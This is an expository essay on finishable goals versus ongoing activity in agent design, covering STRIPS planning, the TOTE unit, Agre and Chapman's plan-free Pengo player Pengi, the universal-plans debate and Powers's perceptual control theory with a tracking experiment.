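# Finishable Goals and Ongoing Activity: Two Models of Behaviour and What They Imply for Designing Agents

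## What it means for a goal to be finishable

In artificial intelligence and psychology, the planning model explains behaviour as the pursuit of goals. An agent (a person, an animal or a machine) takes some condition as its goal, works out a series of actions that would bring it about, carries them out, and is then done. The model took its modern form around 1960 and still shapes how engineers specify tasks for robots and software. On a rival view, an agent is always doing something, and it adopts and drops goals and plans along the way. The disagreement also matters for design, because whoever builds an agent has to decide whether its work should ever end.

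### Building a house and going for a stroll

English verb phrases differ in whether they describe something that can be finished. A builder can build a house in a year, but "she strolled in an hour" sounds wrong, while "she strolled for an hour" is fine. Someone who stops halfway through building a house has not built one, but someone who stops halfway through a stroll has still strolled. In 1957, the philosopher Zeno Vendler sorted verb phrases along these lines into four kinds. Accomplishments, such as building a house, take time and lead up to a set end, while achievements, such as reaching a summit, happen in an instant. Activities, such as running, have successive phases but no set end, and states, such as knowing a name, have no phases. Linguists now call a phrase with a built-in end point telic, from the Greek *telos* (end or goal), and a phrase without one atelic.

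The same words also describe human activities. Setiya (2014), in *The Midlife Crisis*, a philosophical essay on why success can feel empty, defines a telic activity as one whose nature includes a terminal point, at which it is finished and exhausted. Walking home is telic, whereas going for a walk and spending time with friends are atelic, because people can stop doing them but never complete them. Setiya also counts as telic some projects whose terminal point nobody can reach, such as squaring the circle or enumerating the primes. Behaviour that goes on forever may therefore still have an end condition (a test for whether the agent's task is over) that is never met.

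Philosophers usually trace the contrast to Book Theta of the *Metaphysics*, where Aristotle separates *kinesis*, movement or change, from *energeia*, actuality. His test is whether the present and perfect tenses are true at the same time. They are when "we are seeing and have seen", but someone who is learning a thing has not yet learnt it, and someone who is building has not yet built. He lists walking among the movements, next to building. Setiya, following the scholar Aryeh Kosman, takes him to mean walking from one place to another rather than strolling. Burnyeat (2022), in *Kinēsis vs. energeia*, accepts the passage as authentic Aristotle, but argues that it is an isolated fragment, not written for the book in which editors print it, and that the distinction occurs nowhere else in Aristotle's works. Aristotle's authority therefore lends little support to the modern distinction, though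 the grammatical tests work well enough without it.

At least some of the time, the end point that those tests detect comes from how the behaviour is described, which causes trouble later. Parsons, in *The Progressive in English*, discusses how the words "to the store" turn "run", which names a process with no end, into "run to the store", which names an event with one. The runner's legs may move the same way in both cases.

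### Three blocks and a goal test

Research in artificial intelligence produced an exact definition of finishing. A classical planning problem consists of an initial state, a set of operators (the available actions) and a goal test. A solution is a sequence of operators that leads from the initial state to a state that passes the test. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described STRIPS in 1971. It was the first system to work by constructing and executing plans, according to Phil Agre's contribution to *Execution-time Response* (Hammond, Agre and colleagues, 1990), a set of five short statements on using plans in a changing world.

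In STRIPS-style planning, a state is a set of facts. Each operator has preconditions, which must be in the state before the operator can be applied, and effects, which are the facts it deletes and adds. An operator *o* applies in state *s* if pre(*o*) ⊆ *s*, and the next state is (*s* − del(*o*)) ∪ add(*o*). The goal is a set of facts *G*, and the goal test is *G* ⊆ *s*.

Suppose block C sits on block A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Two operators are enough, here in simplified form:

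- TO-TABLE(x, y) requires that x is on y and that x is clear (nothing sits on it). It deletes "x on y" and adds "x on table" and "y clear".
- PUT-ON(x, y) requires that x is on the table and that x and y are both clear. It deletes "x on table" and "y clear" and adds "x on y".

| Step | Action | Facts after the action | Goal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | C on A, A on table, B on table, B clear, C clear | fails |
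| 1 | TO-TABLE(C, A) | A, B and C on table, all clear | fails |
| 2 | PUT-ON(B, C) | B on C, C on table, A on table, A clear, B clear | fails: A is not on B |
| 3 | PUT-ON(A, B) | A on B, B on C, C on table, A clear | passes |

The order in which a planner achieves the parts of a goal matters. If it starts with "A on B", it can finish that part in two steps, by clearing A and stacking it on B, but it then has to take A off again to move B. Achieving the parts one at a time does not guarantee that they will ever be true together, so the test applies to all of *G* in a single state. *A Structure for Plans and Behavior* (Sacerdoti, 1975) describes NOAH, a planner that also looked for a sequence of actions to make a given statement true, but fixed the order of steps only where necessary.

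Only the goal test contains an end condition. A robot could take the tower down and rebuild it indefinitely without violating any operator's preconditions. The planner runs the goal test on a predicted state, before any block has moved. A simple executive, the part of the system that carries out the plan, then stops because it has run out of steps. If someone knocks A off the tower a minute later, the plan includes no response. The early planners could ignore this because they worked in very well-behaved simulated worlds, where a correct sequence of actions would provably achieve the goal (Agre and Chapman, 1988, *What are plans for?*). In such a world, the executive would have reached the goal when it ran out of steps.

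Engineers also have a practical reason to want end conditions. *Hierarchical inclusion*, a section of Steven LaValle's textbook on planning, describes using one plan as a single action inside a larger one. This works only if the smaller plan is certain to terminate, since otherwise the larger plan might never reach its next step.

### Behaviour as the execution of a plan

The psychological version is older than STRIPS. In the 1950s many psychologists explained behaviour by learned links between stimulus and response. Others, notably Edward Tolman, thought that even a rat in a maze has an inner map of it. Edwin Guthrie objected that Tolman's theory left the rat "buried in thought" because it attributed knowledge to the animal without explaining why the animal moved. In the opening chapter of *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, *Images and Plans*, Miller, Galanter and Pribram (1960) granted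 that something must connect knowledge to action. They proposed the Plan, built from a feedback unit called the TOTE (test, operate, test, exit). Agre summarises their central thesis as the claim that the observable structure of an organism's behaviour results from its executing a Plan with the same structure. On this view, if a clerk's afternoon divides into reading a letter, writing a reply and posting it, the clerk is executing a Plan with those parts.

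Agre finds that the book mixes two accounts. In one, the organism retrieves or constructs a whole plan and then executes it, which explains the structure of behaviour but makes the organism almost entirely inflexible. In the other, the organism assembles its plan bit by bit. That explains flexibility, but the plan no longer exists before the behaviour whose structure it was supposed to explain. Agre was a critic with an alternative to offer, so his reading deserves some suspicion, but the book's first pages support it. Their example is someone who decides, while brushing their teeth, to answer a pile of letters after lunch, a plan that contains very little of the afternoon's structure. The book calls such plans "rough, sketchy, flexible anticipations" and says that each smaller activity "runs off as the situation arises".

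Agre and Chapman presented this ambiguity as a choice between two views. On the plan-as-program view, an agent acts by running a stored sequence of steps through a simple interpreter that adds no judgement of its own. On the plan-as-communication view, a plan is advice, like a friend's directions to a station, which the agent interprets while it keeps deciding what to do. Engineering also has a much looser usage. In *A plan* (LaValle, 2020), a plan may be a sequence of actions, but it may also specify actions as a function of the agent's current state. If any rule from states to actions counts as a plan, nearly everything that behaves regularly is executing one, and the thesis of 1960 is trivially true. The thesis is worth arguing about only on the plan-as-program view.

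### Goals that end, goals that last, and activity without a goal

A finishable goal, such as posting a letter, is a condition that ends the pursuit once it is true. Agent programmers call this an achievement goal. A maintenance goal, such as keeping a houseplant alive, is a condition to keep true, or to restore when it fails, and the work is never complete. Ongoing activity, such as an aimless stroll, is behaviour with no end condition of its own, so the agent can stop it but cannot complete it.

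The distinction between telic and atelic is too coarse to separate the last two. Setiya mentions in a footnote that the philosopher Sebastian Rödl treats health as an "infinite" end, and objects that health is a state, not an activity. The difference matters to an agent designer because an agent responsible for a state, such as health or a living houseplant, can test whether the state still holds and may rest for as long as it does. There is no such test for a stroll, and a person who rests has stopped strolling.

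The same test can serve a finishable goal or a maintenance goal, depending on what the software does after the test passes. James Firby's statement in Hammond and colleagues describes a robot execution system in which a plan is a list of tasks, each with a satisfaction test, a window of activity and several methods for different circumstances. The system picks an unsatisfied task and tries a method on it, and it may run the task as many times as necessary to keep it satisfied during its window. Outside the window, the task no longer counts. "The door is shut" would be a finishable goal if the robot dropped the task after the first success, but under Firby's scheme it is a maintenance goal while the window is open. Agent programmers have since defined maintenance goals formally.

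### Four claims that come apart

People who defend or attack "the planning model" often have different things in view. At least four claims are in play:

- Behaviour comes from executing plans.
- Behaviour is directed at outcomes.
- Those outcomes can be finished.
- Learning can be finished, so that an agent at some point knows what it needs and only has to apply it.

Someone looking for the way out of an unfamiliar building may follow the exit signs, deciding at each corner by what is in sight. This person has no stored sequence of steps but does have a finishable goal, which is to get out. Agre and Chapman insist that an agent can engage in "sensible, organized, goal-directed activity without using plans at all". Evidence that an agent is not executing a plan therefore does not show that it lacks a goal, though both critics and defenders of planning have sometimes assumed that it does.

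An old washing machine with a timer is the reverse case. It fills, washes, rinses and spins in a fixed order, whether the drum holds muddy shirts or is empty. The designer wanted clean clothes, but no part of the machine responds to whether the clothes are clean, so the machine itself executes a plan without being directed at an outcome.

A night watchman who walks a written route every hour executes a plan, and for the sake of an outcome, a secure building. But no round completes the job of keeping the building secure. One can therefore deny that outcomes are finishable and keep both plans and outcomes. (The opposite move is not available: outcomes cannot be finishable unless there are outcomes.)

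Whether an agent learns is independent of whether its goals can be finished. Each of a courier's deliveries ends, but the courier may go on learning the streets for as long as the city keeps changing. A thermostat has a goal that never ends and learns nothing. The question of learning did not arise for early planners, because they had no memory of previous episodes and planned from scratch every time, as Richard Alterman notes in Hammond and colleagues. His own adaptive planner reuses old routines and "gradually settles, and re-settles" into habits suited to the places where it usually acts. The word "re-settles" suggests that he did not expect these habits to be final.

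### Can one redescribe every activity as a goal?

Defenders of finishable goals can answer any appeal to ongoing activity by redescribing the activity in terms of finishable goals. They can say that strolling is reaching the next lamp post, and then the one after it. If that chain of small goals looks contrived, they can call strolling a single goal about the afternoon as a whole, that it should contain an hour's walk. Setiya himself concedes much of this. MIT News' *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis* quotes him as agreeing that most of what a person does at a given time is "describable in both ways", and his essay concedes that nobody can simply spend time with friends, because they have to spend it in some endeavour that will end.

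The answer is correct, but it applies to any behaviour at all. A behaviour can be written as a history, a sequence of states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, and a goal as the set of histories that count as success. For any agent, we can choose the set that contains only the histories the agent would produce, so that it always succeeds. We can do the same for a stone rolling downhill. The existence of a goal description therefore tells us nothing about the agent unless we restrict which goals are allowed.

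Defining goals over whole histories can obscure whether a goal is finishable. "The letter gets posted" becomes true at some moment and stays true. "The room never falls below 18 degrees" can become false on any cold night, but over an unlimited future it is never settled as true, so this goal has no end condition. Adding a deadline gives it one, because "the room never falls below 18 degrees before midnight" is settled at midnight. For most of the evening, an agent with the deadline behaves like one with a maintenance goal. Only near midnight does it behave differently, since it can switch the heating off a little early if the room will stay warm enough until then.

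The chain of lamp posts has a different weakness: something has to supply the next lamp post. If a process in the walker keeps issuing new goals and has no end condition of its own, the ongoing activity has only moved up a level. Setiya's advice to a scientist who feels that her discoveries add up to nothing depends on this point. She could solve the same problems whether she works in order to solve them or solves them in order to be working.

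When several descriptions of a goal fit the same record of behaviour, choosing between them takes evidence about what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Offering a walker a lift can help show whether they are going home or out for a stroll, because only someone going home has a reason to accept. Researchers can also undo a result after the agent has achieved it and see whether the agent comes back to restore it, as it would for a maintenance goal, or has moved on. If the walker is really aiming for one lamp post after another, they should do something at the lamp posts, such as slow down or look for the next one, and anyone proposing this description should be able to predict where this happens before watching. With a machine, researchers can often look in the program for a stored end condition, but in an animal they have to infer one.

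None of this settles whether a plan produced the behaviour. Agre holds that the structure an observer sees can emerge from an agent's continual interaction with its surroundings, so behaviour could divide sharply into parts, with pauses in the predicted places, without any plan. Another approach is to build agents of both kinds and compare them. Bryson did this in *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, using a fast-changing simulated world with many conflicting goals, and reports that a reactive agent with a hierarchical organisation outperformed fully parallel ones. This result is a reason to build some plan-like structure into an agent for a world of that sort. It is much weaker evidence that animals contain such structure, and it does not show whether the goals inside the structure ever finish.

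## Pengi: a game-playing program that makes no plans

Pengi is a computer program that plays an arcade game without making or following plans. Phil Agre and David Chapman built it at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in the 1980s as part of their case against the plan-as-program view. In *Pengi* (1987), they accept that people often make and follow plans, but argue that "before and beneath any planning ahead" people are continually deciding what to do now, and that a simple machine doing the same can look as if it had planned.

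### Four objections to executing plans

In their 1988 essay, Agre and Chapman give four reasons to doubt that agents act by running plans as programs. One is that plans are hard to construct. If a plan is a program, a planner has to write programs automatically, and there are questions about programs that no general method can answer. Chapman had proved results of this kind about planning in 1987, and the difficulty grows quickly as the descriptions of actions become more realistic.

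A second reason is that the world changes in ways the planner did not predict. An executive can check the preconditions of each step, but this catches only some of the problems. Putting trousers on over shoes may violate no precondition and still not be sensible. Opportunities are even harder to detect. Someone going to the kitchen for a pen should stop if they see one on a desk outside the door, even though no step of the plan has failed. The executive would have to know as much as the planner to recognise when a plan is no longer worth following.

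The third objection is that no planner can specify everything in a realistic task, yet a simple executive needs everything spelled out. Planning researchers proposed a library of subplans that each guarantee a certain result, so that the planner can ignore how they work. But whoever writes a subplan then has to make it work in all circumstances, which is very difficult.

Finally, an agent has to connect the words of a plan to the things in front of it. In the three-block problem, PUT-ON(A, B) works because the blocks come with names. Suitcases at an airport and cars in a car park don't come with names, and an agent may need a good deal of knowledge to tell which one the plan refers to. Agre and Chapman think that identifying the objects is much of the work of using a plan, and that research on planning had hardly addressed it.

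### How Pengi plays

In the game Pengo, the player steers a penguin around a board full of ice cubes while bees hunt it. A bee can kill the penguin by stinging it or by kicking an ice cube into it. The penguin can kill bees only by kicking ice cubes at them. A kicked cube slides in a straight line and stops if it hits another cube. The bees tend to move towards the penguin but change direction at random every few seconds. In his doctoral thesis, *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, Agre (1988) remarks that a player who rigidly follows a plan to get behind a certain cube and kick it at a certain bee is likely to lose.

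Pengi's visual system finds things on the board, and its central system chooses actions. The visual system places markers on the image and moves them in a few standard ways. It can look for an object of a given shape or colour, check whether things are lined up, or move a marker until it meets something. A combination of these operations is a visual routine, an idea Agre and Chapman took from the vision researcher Shimon Ullman. For example, to predict where a kicked ice cube will stop without simulating the game, Pengi starts from a marker tracking the cube, looks along the cube's direction of travel and drops a second marker on the first thing in the way.

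A conventional program would name the bees BEE-34, BEE-35 and so on, and keep a model of where each one is. Pengi instead uses entities such as the-bee-I-am-chasing, defined by their role in what the penguin is doing. When the penguin turns from one bee to another, the-bee-I-am-chasing becomes the second bee, and everything Pengi could do about the first applies unchanged to the second. Agre calls this deictic representation, from the Greek for pointing or showing. He thinks that people rely on it too, and that it explains some of their mistakes. Sitting outside a café, he once put his coffee mug on his newspaper to hold it down in the wind. When he later lifted the mug to drink, the newspaper blew away. The mug had two roles, and he had kept track of only one. One anecdote from the theory's author is weak evidence about people, but it illustrates the kind of mistake the theory predicts.

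The central system is built entirely from combinational logic, a circuit of gates whose output depends only on its present input. It has no memory, so it cannot keep its place in a plan. At each clock tick, it takes in information about the entities and outputs three bits, which set the joystick and the kick button. Only the visual system, with its markers, keeps information from one tick to the next.

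### Two ice cubes and a bee

Pengi's best trick is for hitting a bee when no ice cube is lined up with it. The penguin can kick one cube (the projectile) to the right so that a second cube (the stop) halts it directly above the bee, and then kick the projectile down. A planner might make a four-step plan to do this, and Pengi may well take the same four actions, but for different reasons.

| Action | Why a plan executive takes it | Why Pengi takes it |
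|---|---|---|
| Go to the left of the projectile | It is step 1 | No cube is in line with the bee, but the stop could halt this one where it would be |
| Kick the projectile right | It is step 2 | The penguin is beside the projectile and the way to the stop is clear |
| Go to the top of the projectile | It is step 3 | The projectile is now in line with the bee |
| Kick the projectile down | It is step 4 | The penguin is next to a cube in line with a bee, with nothing in between |

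At the fourth action, the executive kicks because its program counter, the number that tracks its place in the plan, has reached four, whereas Pengi kicks because doing so is likely to kill the bee. Pengi's own earlier kick put the cube there, but Pengi would kick it now however it had got there.

Someone watching the screen might see no difference between the two systems until something disrupted the game. If we set up the board by hand as it would be just before the last kick, Pengi would kick at once, while an executive at the start of its plan would first walk round to the left of the cube. If another bee moved into an easy line of fire halfway through, Pengi could attack that one and perhaps return to the first. An executive that only monitors its plan for failure would continue its attack on the first bee, since nothing has gone wrong.

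Even repetitive behaviour can arise without a stored loop. Spector's lecture notes, *Situated Activity*, reduce one escape from a bee to two rules: run away when a bee is chasing you, and kick through any wall you run into. A penguin that follows these rules will alternate between running and kicking for as long as the chase lasts, although neither rule includes an instruction to repeat.

The trick undermines the 1960 thesis by showing that behaviour can be structured like a plan without being produced by a plan with that structure. It does not show that people lack such plans. Much of the foresight in Pengi's play came from its designers, who imagined common patterns of play and wired the circuit to handle the situations in them. Agre admits this, and says that Pengi looks ahead partly because its tactics rest on an understanding of what tends to happen next in the game. He also considers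 whether the circuit is itself a plan, and answers that the word would then be so broad as to "border on uselessness". LaValle defines the word that broadly, so that a plan can be any rule that maps states to actions.

### Pengi has goals

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, complains that people commonly mistake Pengi for a reactive program. The 1988 essay describes its activity as "directed toward particular concrete goals", and lists killing certain bees, staying clear of others, getting next to useful ice cubes and winning the game. Most of these goals, such as killing a bee and winning, are finishable, but staying clear of bees is a maintenance goal. Pengi is therefore a counterexample to only the first of the planning model's four claims, that behaviour comes from executing plans.

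Agre and Chapman accept that "many other activities do require plans," and that Pengi itself might sometimes have to consult one if the game got harder. Agre compares Pengi's method to making an omelette by repeatedly looking for something that needs doing and then doing it. The cook may take the steps in a different order each time, depending on what they notice, but has to know roughly which steps an omelette needs, and can stop once it is made.

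Chapman's 1989 reply comes closer to the idea of ongoing activity. He says that planners solve problems, which can be solved once and for all, whereas Pengi was "designed to lead a life" among recurring opportunities for action. The program gives this claim little support. A game of Pengo ends when the player wins or the penguin dies, so what Pengi did in one game had no effect on the next.

### Directions to the subway

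Agre and Chapman illustrate plan-as-communication with the route from Agre's flat in Boston to a subway station about three blocks away, which is hard to describe without a map. They gave three people who did not know the area a single sentence of directions: turn left outside, walk to the end of the street, cross Essex Street, go left up the hill and take the first right. All three followed it without difficulty, though they had not been told that Essex Street had no sign near that corner, that they would have to go round a fence, or that the entrance to a car park did not count as the first right. "The hill" was clear enough because only one hill was visible from that spot. A simple interpreter that ran the sentence as a program would have failed at the fence.

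Agre and Chapman also videotaped people playing arcade games in pairs. When one player shouted "Turn left!", the other usually did not turn left straight away. She might have to reach the opening first, or she might turn right to shoot a monster that would otherwise have shot her in the back. Neither player regarded this as disobedience. Agre and Chapman suggest that people use their own plans much as they use advice from others, and that a plan can therefore leave out whatever its user can work out on the spot. Their observations support this for advice from someone else, but it remains a conjecture for plans that people make for themselves. Chapman (1990) later studied the use of instructions with a second program, Sonja.

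They owed part of this view to Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) points out that artificial intelligence researchers equivocate when they call plans models of action. In a weak sense, a plan stands for an action so that someone can think about it in advance. In the strict sense, a plan has the same structure as the action, as a model of a DNA molecule does with the molecule. Suchman contrasts the view that plans come before action and prescribe it with the view that plans derive from situated action, meaning action in particular circumstances.

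Her preface to *Plans and Situated Actions* retells Thomas Gladwin's comparison of two kinds of navigator. A European navigator charts a course and relates every move to it. A navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, starts with a destination but no charted course, and steers by the wind, the waves and the stars as conditions change.

### A counting argument and a stack of blocks

In 1989, Matthew Ginsberg of Stanford University argued in *Universal Planning* that programs like Pengi could not work for problems of an interesting size. A universal plan assigns an action to every possible situation, so the agent only has to look up what to do. Ginsberg counts Pengi as an approximate universal plan, and he objects that the table or circuit that stores a universal plan must in general be enormous.

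Suppose an agent has *n* independent yes-or-no sensors, so it can be in 2ⁿ situations. If it can take any combination of *a* actions in each situation, there are 2 to the power (*a* × 2ⁿ) universal plans. Suppose a circuit with *g* gates has to represent one of these plans. Each gate is one of 16 types, and each of its two inputs, like each of the *a* outputs, comes from one of *g* + *n* places, so there are at most 16ᵍ(*g* + *n*)²ᵍ⁺ᵃ circuits. There are enough circuits for all the plans only if *g* grows roughly as fast as 2ⁿ. For a single yes-or-no decision, this requires about 31,000 gates with 20 sensors and about 20 million with 30.

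Chapman replied that Ginsberg's argument is about arbitrary functions. It would also prove that vision is impossible, because an image has far more than 30 pixels. Real tasks have structure, which a designer can use to make the circuit much smaller. Pengi also has state, so it can act differently on the same sensor readings if its markers are in different places, which a universal plan, as Ginsberg defines it, cannot do.

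Ginsberg's example of a hard case was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", for which a universal plan has to cover more than 9! (362,880) situations. Chapman spent a day writing Blockhead, a program that copies any stack of lettered blocks. He showed it working with 45 blocks, which allow about 10⁵⁶ arrangements, on a circuit of 152 gates. Blockhead marks the bottom block of the stack it has to copy, finds another block with the same letter, clears away whatever is on top of it and puts it in place. Then it moves the marker up one block and repeats. The circuit can be so small because Blockhead ignores every block that does not matter at the moment. The copy is complete when the marker reaches the empty space above the stack, so Blockhead has an end condition even though it has no plan.

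This answers the fruitcake example but not all of Ginsberg's concerns. He had already complained that Nils Nilsson solved the same problem only by giving the agent sensors designed for it. Chapman replied that his own visual operations are general-purpose, except for reading letters. But Chapman himself worked out the method for copying a stack, whereas a planner is supposed to find a method without such help. Ginsberg accepted that Pengi's approach suits video games, but doubted that it suits tasks in which an agent can do better by thinking longer. If a baby kept moving the blocks Ginsberg was trying to stack, he might carry two at once or lock the baby in the bathroom. It is hard to believe that anyone would wire such responses into an agent beforehand.

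Marcel Schoppers, who coined the term "universal plan", also joined the debate with *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989), where he defended stored reactions as a way to gain speed by using more storage space. Jonsson and Backstrom write in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* that none of these papers settled the question formally. They proved that, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false, some planning problems have no universal plan that is small, fast and able to get to the goal whenever it can be reached. Small and fast here mean that size and running time grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The result is evidence against replacing planners with small circuits everywhere, though such a circuit may still exist for a particular well-structured task, such as copying a stack.

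### Are Pengi's wires symbols?

Other critics denied that Pengi and similar systems departed from symbolic artificial intelligence. In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) took researchers such as Suchman to be claiming that planning and representation are irrelevant to everyday activity, and that symbolic theories cannot explain rapid interaction with a changing world. They set out to show that symbolic theories can explain such interaction. Herbert Simon had a stake in the matter because he was a founder of symbolic artificial intelligence.

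Pengi shows why this dispute was hard to settle. Suppose one of its wires is on whenever the-bee-I-am-attacking is running away. If a symbol is anything inside a system that stands for something outside it, the wire carries a symbol. Agre had already rejected this description in 1988. He thought names such as the-bee-I-am-attacking were conveniences for the theorist, who needed to explain how the program stays causally connected to the bee. He also complained that any phenomenon in human life can be seen as planning "if looked at right", and one could say the same of symbol processing.

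Suchman (1993) replied in the same volume of *Cognitive Science* with *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action*. Her thesis had called plans derivative, but not irrelevant. Clancey, a third respondent, charged Vera and Simon with confusing structures in the brain with the representations that people read, write and imagine. The dispute about symbols hardly matters to the question of whether behaviour comes from executing plans, because Pengi stores no sequence of steps even if every wire in it carries a symbol.

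### One program and one game

Pengi is limited evidence because it is a single program, which Agre and Chapman wired by hand and only partly finished. Agre reports that it wins from time to time and plays a little better than he does, but Chapman, an expert, plays in subtler ways that they could not describe. Pengi also does silly things in situations they had not yet wired it to handle. Chapman says that no planner could survive in Pengo, but he would have to test one in the game to establish this.

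The setting also suits the design. Pengi can always see the whole board, so it never needs to remember what is behind it. Its simulated vision reads the positions of bees and cubes from the game's internal data instead of working them out from a picture, so Pengi does not address part of the fourth objection, how an agent picks out the things a plan refers to. Chapman himself thinks the best criticisms of Pengi are that it works in only one domain, does not improve with practice and cannot cope with some kinds of novelty. Agre grants that its success proves nothing about making breakfast. But Pengi does establish that organised, goal-directed behaviour is possible without a plan, because showing that takes only one working example.

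Designers may find it more useful to ask which features of a setting make such a simple agent sufficient. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill (1997) developed formal tools for describing those features, including the conventions that agents themselves maintain. For instance, someone who always puts the keys back on the same hook does not need to remember where they are.

### Planners that keep planning

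Some planners of the 1980s already replanned when problems arose during execution. Agre and Chapman criticised this, comparing it to changing a car's direction only after it has hit something. Agre later described two ways forward. Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, dispensed with plans and built robots from layers of simple controllers that connected sensors to motors. Others, including Michael Georgeff, Amy Lansky and James Firby, sought to combine planning with improvisation. *Reasoning and Planning in Dynamic Domains*, a report on a mobile robot called Flakey, contrasts its system with the usual kind, which planned an entire course of action before acting.

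Chapman expected such hybrids to combine "the worst features of both approaches", but robot builders kept building them. In one three-layer design of the 1990s, a planner sets tasks, a sequencer chooses methods for them as conditions change, and a layer of skills, such as moving to a given point, deals directly with the sensors and motors. Controllers for legged robots and self-driving cars now often replan continually. They compute a short plan, carry out the first part, discard the rest and plan again from wherever the machine now is.

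Jonsson and Backstrom show that replanning after every step can go wrong even when every plan is correct. Imagine a robot that has to press a button and can also switch a lamp on and off. When the lamp is on, it plans to switch the lamp off and then press the button. When the lamp is off, it plans to switch it on and then press the button. Either plan would work, but the robot carries out only the first step before planning again, so it switches the lamp on and off forever. This cannot happen if every plan is as short as possible, because each step then brings the robot closer to the goal. A designer who wants an agent to finish therefore has to ensure that it makes progress from one plan to the next.

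Continual replanning largely answers the objection about unpredictable events. Like Pengi, a controller that keeps replanning acts on the present situation rather than on its place in a list of steps, though it still simulates the future, which Pengi does not. Replanning does much less to answer the objection that somebody has to relate the plan to the situation. However often a planner produces PUT-ON(A, B), the robot still has to find out which block is A. Language-model agents, which can take their plans as ordinary text, also have to relate those plans to the situation.

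## Tracking a moving target: control that never exits

Pengi chooses an action at every clock tick, but its games end, so it cannot show whether purposeful behaviour needs an end condition. Two feedback models from psychology differ on this point. In both, an agent compares how things are with how they should be and acts on the difference. The TOTE unit of 1960 stops when the difference is gone, while the control loop that William Powers used to explain behaviour has no instruction to stop.

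### Hammering a nail

Miller, Galanter and Pribram illustrate the TOTE unit with a person hammering a nail. The person tests whether the head of the nail sticks up. If it does, they hammer (the operation) and test again. Once the head is flush with the board, the unit exits and something else can begin. Hammering itself consists of two smaller TOTE units, one for lifting the hammer and one for bringing it down. Because a unit can contain smaller ones, a whole Plan can be a hierarchy of them.

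A TOTE unit is more flexible than a stored list of steps, because the number of blows depends on the nail. It also tests the real nail, whereas a STRIPS planner tests a predicted state. But a unit must exit before the next one can start. Miller and his colleagues compare this transfer to the way control passes between instructions in a computer program. After the exit, the unit no longer tests the nail, so if the nail works loose overnight, nothing happens until something calls the unit again.

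### A loop with a set point

Powers set out perceptual control theory in his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*, which holds that organisms act to keep certain perceptions at internally set values. Powers called such a value a reference signal; engineers call it a set point. A driver who wants to see the car in the middle of the lane turns the wheel by whatever amount keeps it there, whether the road bends or the wind blows. The driver's hand movements may look erratic, but the car's position in the lane hardly changes.

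Bourbon and Powers (1993), in *Models and their worlds*, wrote the loop as a short program that imitates a person using a handle to keep a cursor level with a moving target. Let *h*, *c* and *t* be the positions of the handle, cursor and target, *d* any outside disturbance to the cursor, and *r* the set point. The program repeats four steps, each time advancing the clock by *dt*, a thirtieth of a second:

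1. Work out the cursor position: *c* = *h* + *d*.
2. Perceive the gap between cursor and target: *p* = *c* − *t*.
3. Compare the gap with the set point: error = *r* − *p*.
4. Add *k* × error × *dt* to the handle position.

The handle therefore moves at a speed proportional to the error, and the constant *k* sets how fast it moves for an error of a given size. No step checks whether the work is complete. When the error is zero, the handle stays still, but the program keeps making the comparison.

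### Half a centimetre behind

Suppose the target stands still and a disturbance pushes the cursor away from it at 2 cm per second. The hand moves the cursor back at a speed of 4 per second times the error. If *x* is the distance from cursor to target in centimetres, then

d*x*/d*t* = 2 − 4*x*.

The distance starts at zero and grows toward 2/4 = 0.5 cm, where the two speeds cancel. It is 0.43 cm after half a second and 0.49 cm after one second. The hand never brings the distance back to zero, because it would stop moving there and the disturbance would increase the distance again.

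Doubling the strength of the correction from 4 to 8 per second would halve the gap. But people react with a delay, and a loop that responds too strongly to out-of-date errors swings back and forth. At 4 per second, the swings would grow without limit if the delay were longer than about 0.39 seconds (π/2 divided by 4). *Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated by negative feedback control* therefore compares Powers's model with one that extrapolates the motion and controls the extrapolated position.

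A TOTE unit could do the same job if it exited at zero error and restarted whenever the error reached 1 cm. It could not use the proportional correction, because the error would settle at 0.5 cm and the unit would never exit. Suppose instead that it moves the cursor back at a constant 6 cm per second. Against the disturbance, this reduces a 1 cm error to zero in a quarter of a second, and the unit exits. Half a second later the error is 1 cm again and something has to restart the unit, so it finishes its task 80 times a minute.

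The average error is 0.5 cm in both cases, so average accuracy alone could not distinguish the two mechanisms. A recording of the error over time could, because the loop produces a steady gap and the TOTE unit produces a sawtooth. Doubling the speed of the disturbance would also distinguish them, because the loop would fall 1 cm behind while the TOTE unit would still keep the error between 0 and 1 cm.

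A task can therefore continue through any number of exits. Whatever restarts the TOTE unit has to monitor the error during the pauses, so this version also needs a process that never exits, like the one that keeps supplying the stroller's next lamp post. We cannot tell from the arithmetic which mechanism people use, and a TOTE unit that restarted whenever the error reached a hundredth of a centimetre would be hard to distinguish from a continuous loop.

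### One person and three models

Bourbon and Powers tested the loop on one participant, who practised with a target that moved up and down at a constant speed. From the last minute of practice they estimated *k* (8.64 per second) and the set point (one screen unit below the target, on a screen 200 units high). They then used the unchanged model to predict two new runs, a few minutes before the participant attempted them without practice. In one, the target's speed varied at random. In the other, a hidden random disturbance also moved the cursor.

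They also built two rival models. A stimulus-response model moved the handle in proportion to the target's position. A "cognitive" model repeated the movement pattern from the practice period, so it is a pure case of plan-as-program. The table gives the correlation between each model's handle positions and the participant's.

| Condition | Control loop | Stimulus-response | Stored plan |
|---|---|---|---|
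| Regular target | .989 | .977 | .977 |
| Random target speeds | .981 | .989 | .230 |
| Random speeds and hidden disturbance | .996 | .296 | .119 |

The stored plan fails when the target moves unpredictably, and the stimulus-response model fails when the same handle movement has a different effect. Bourbon and Powers admit that a cognitive model could cope with the random speeds if it reassessed the situation at every instant, but they would then call it a control system. By that definition, the machines that replan continually are control systems too. The experiment is strong evidence against executing a fixed plan in this task, but it doesn't provide evidence against planning itself.

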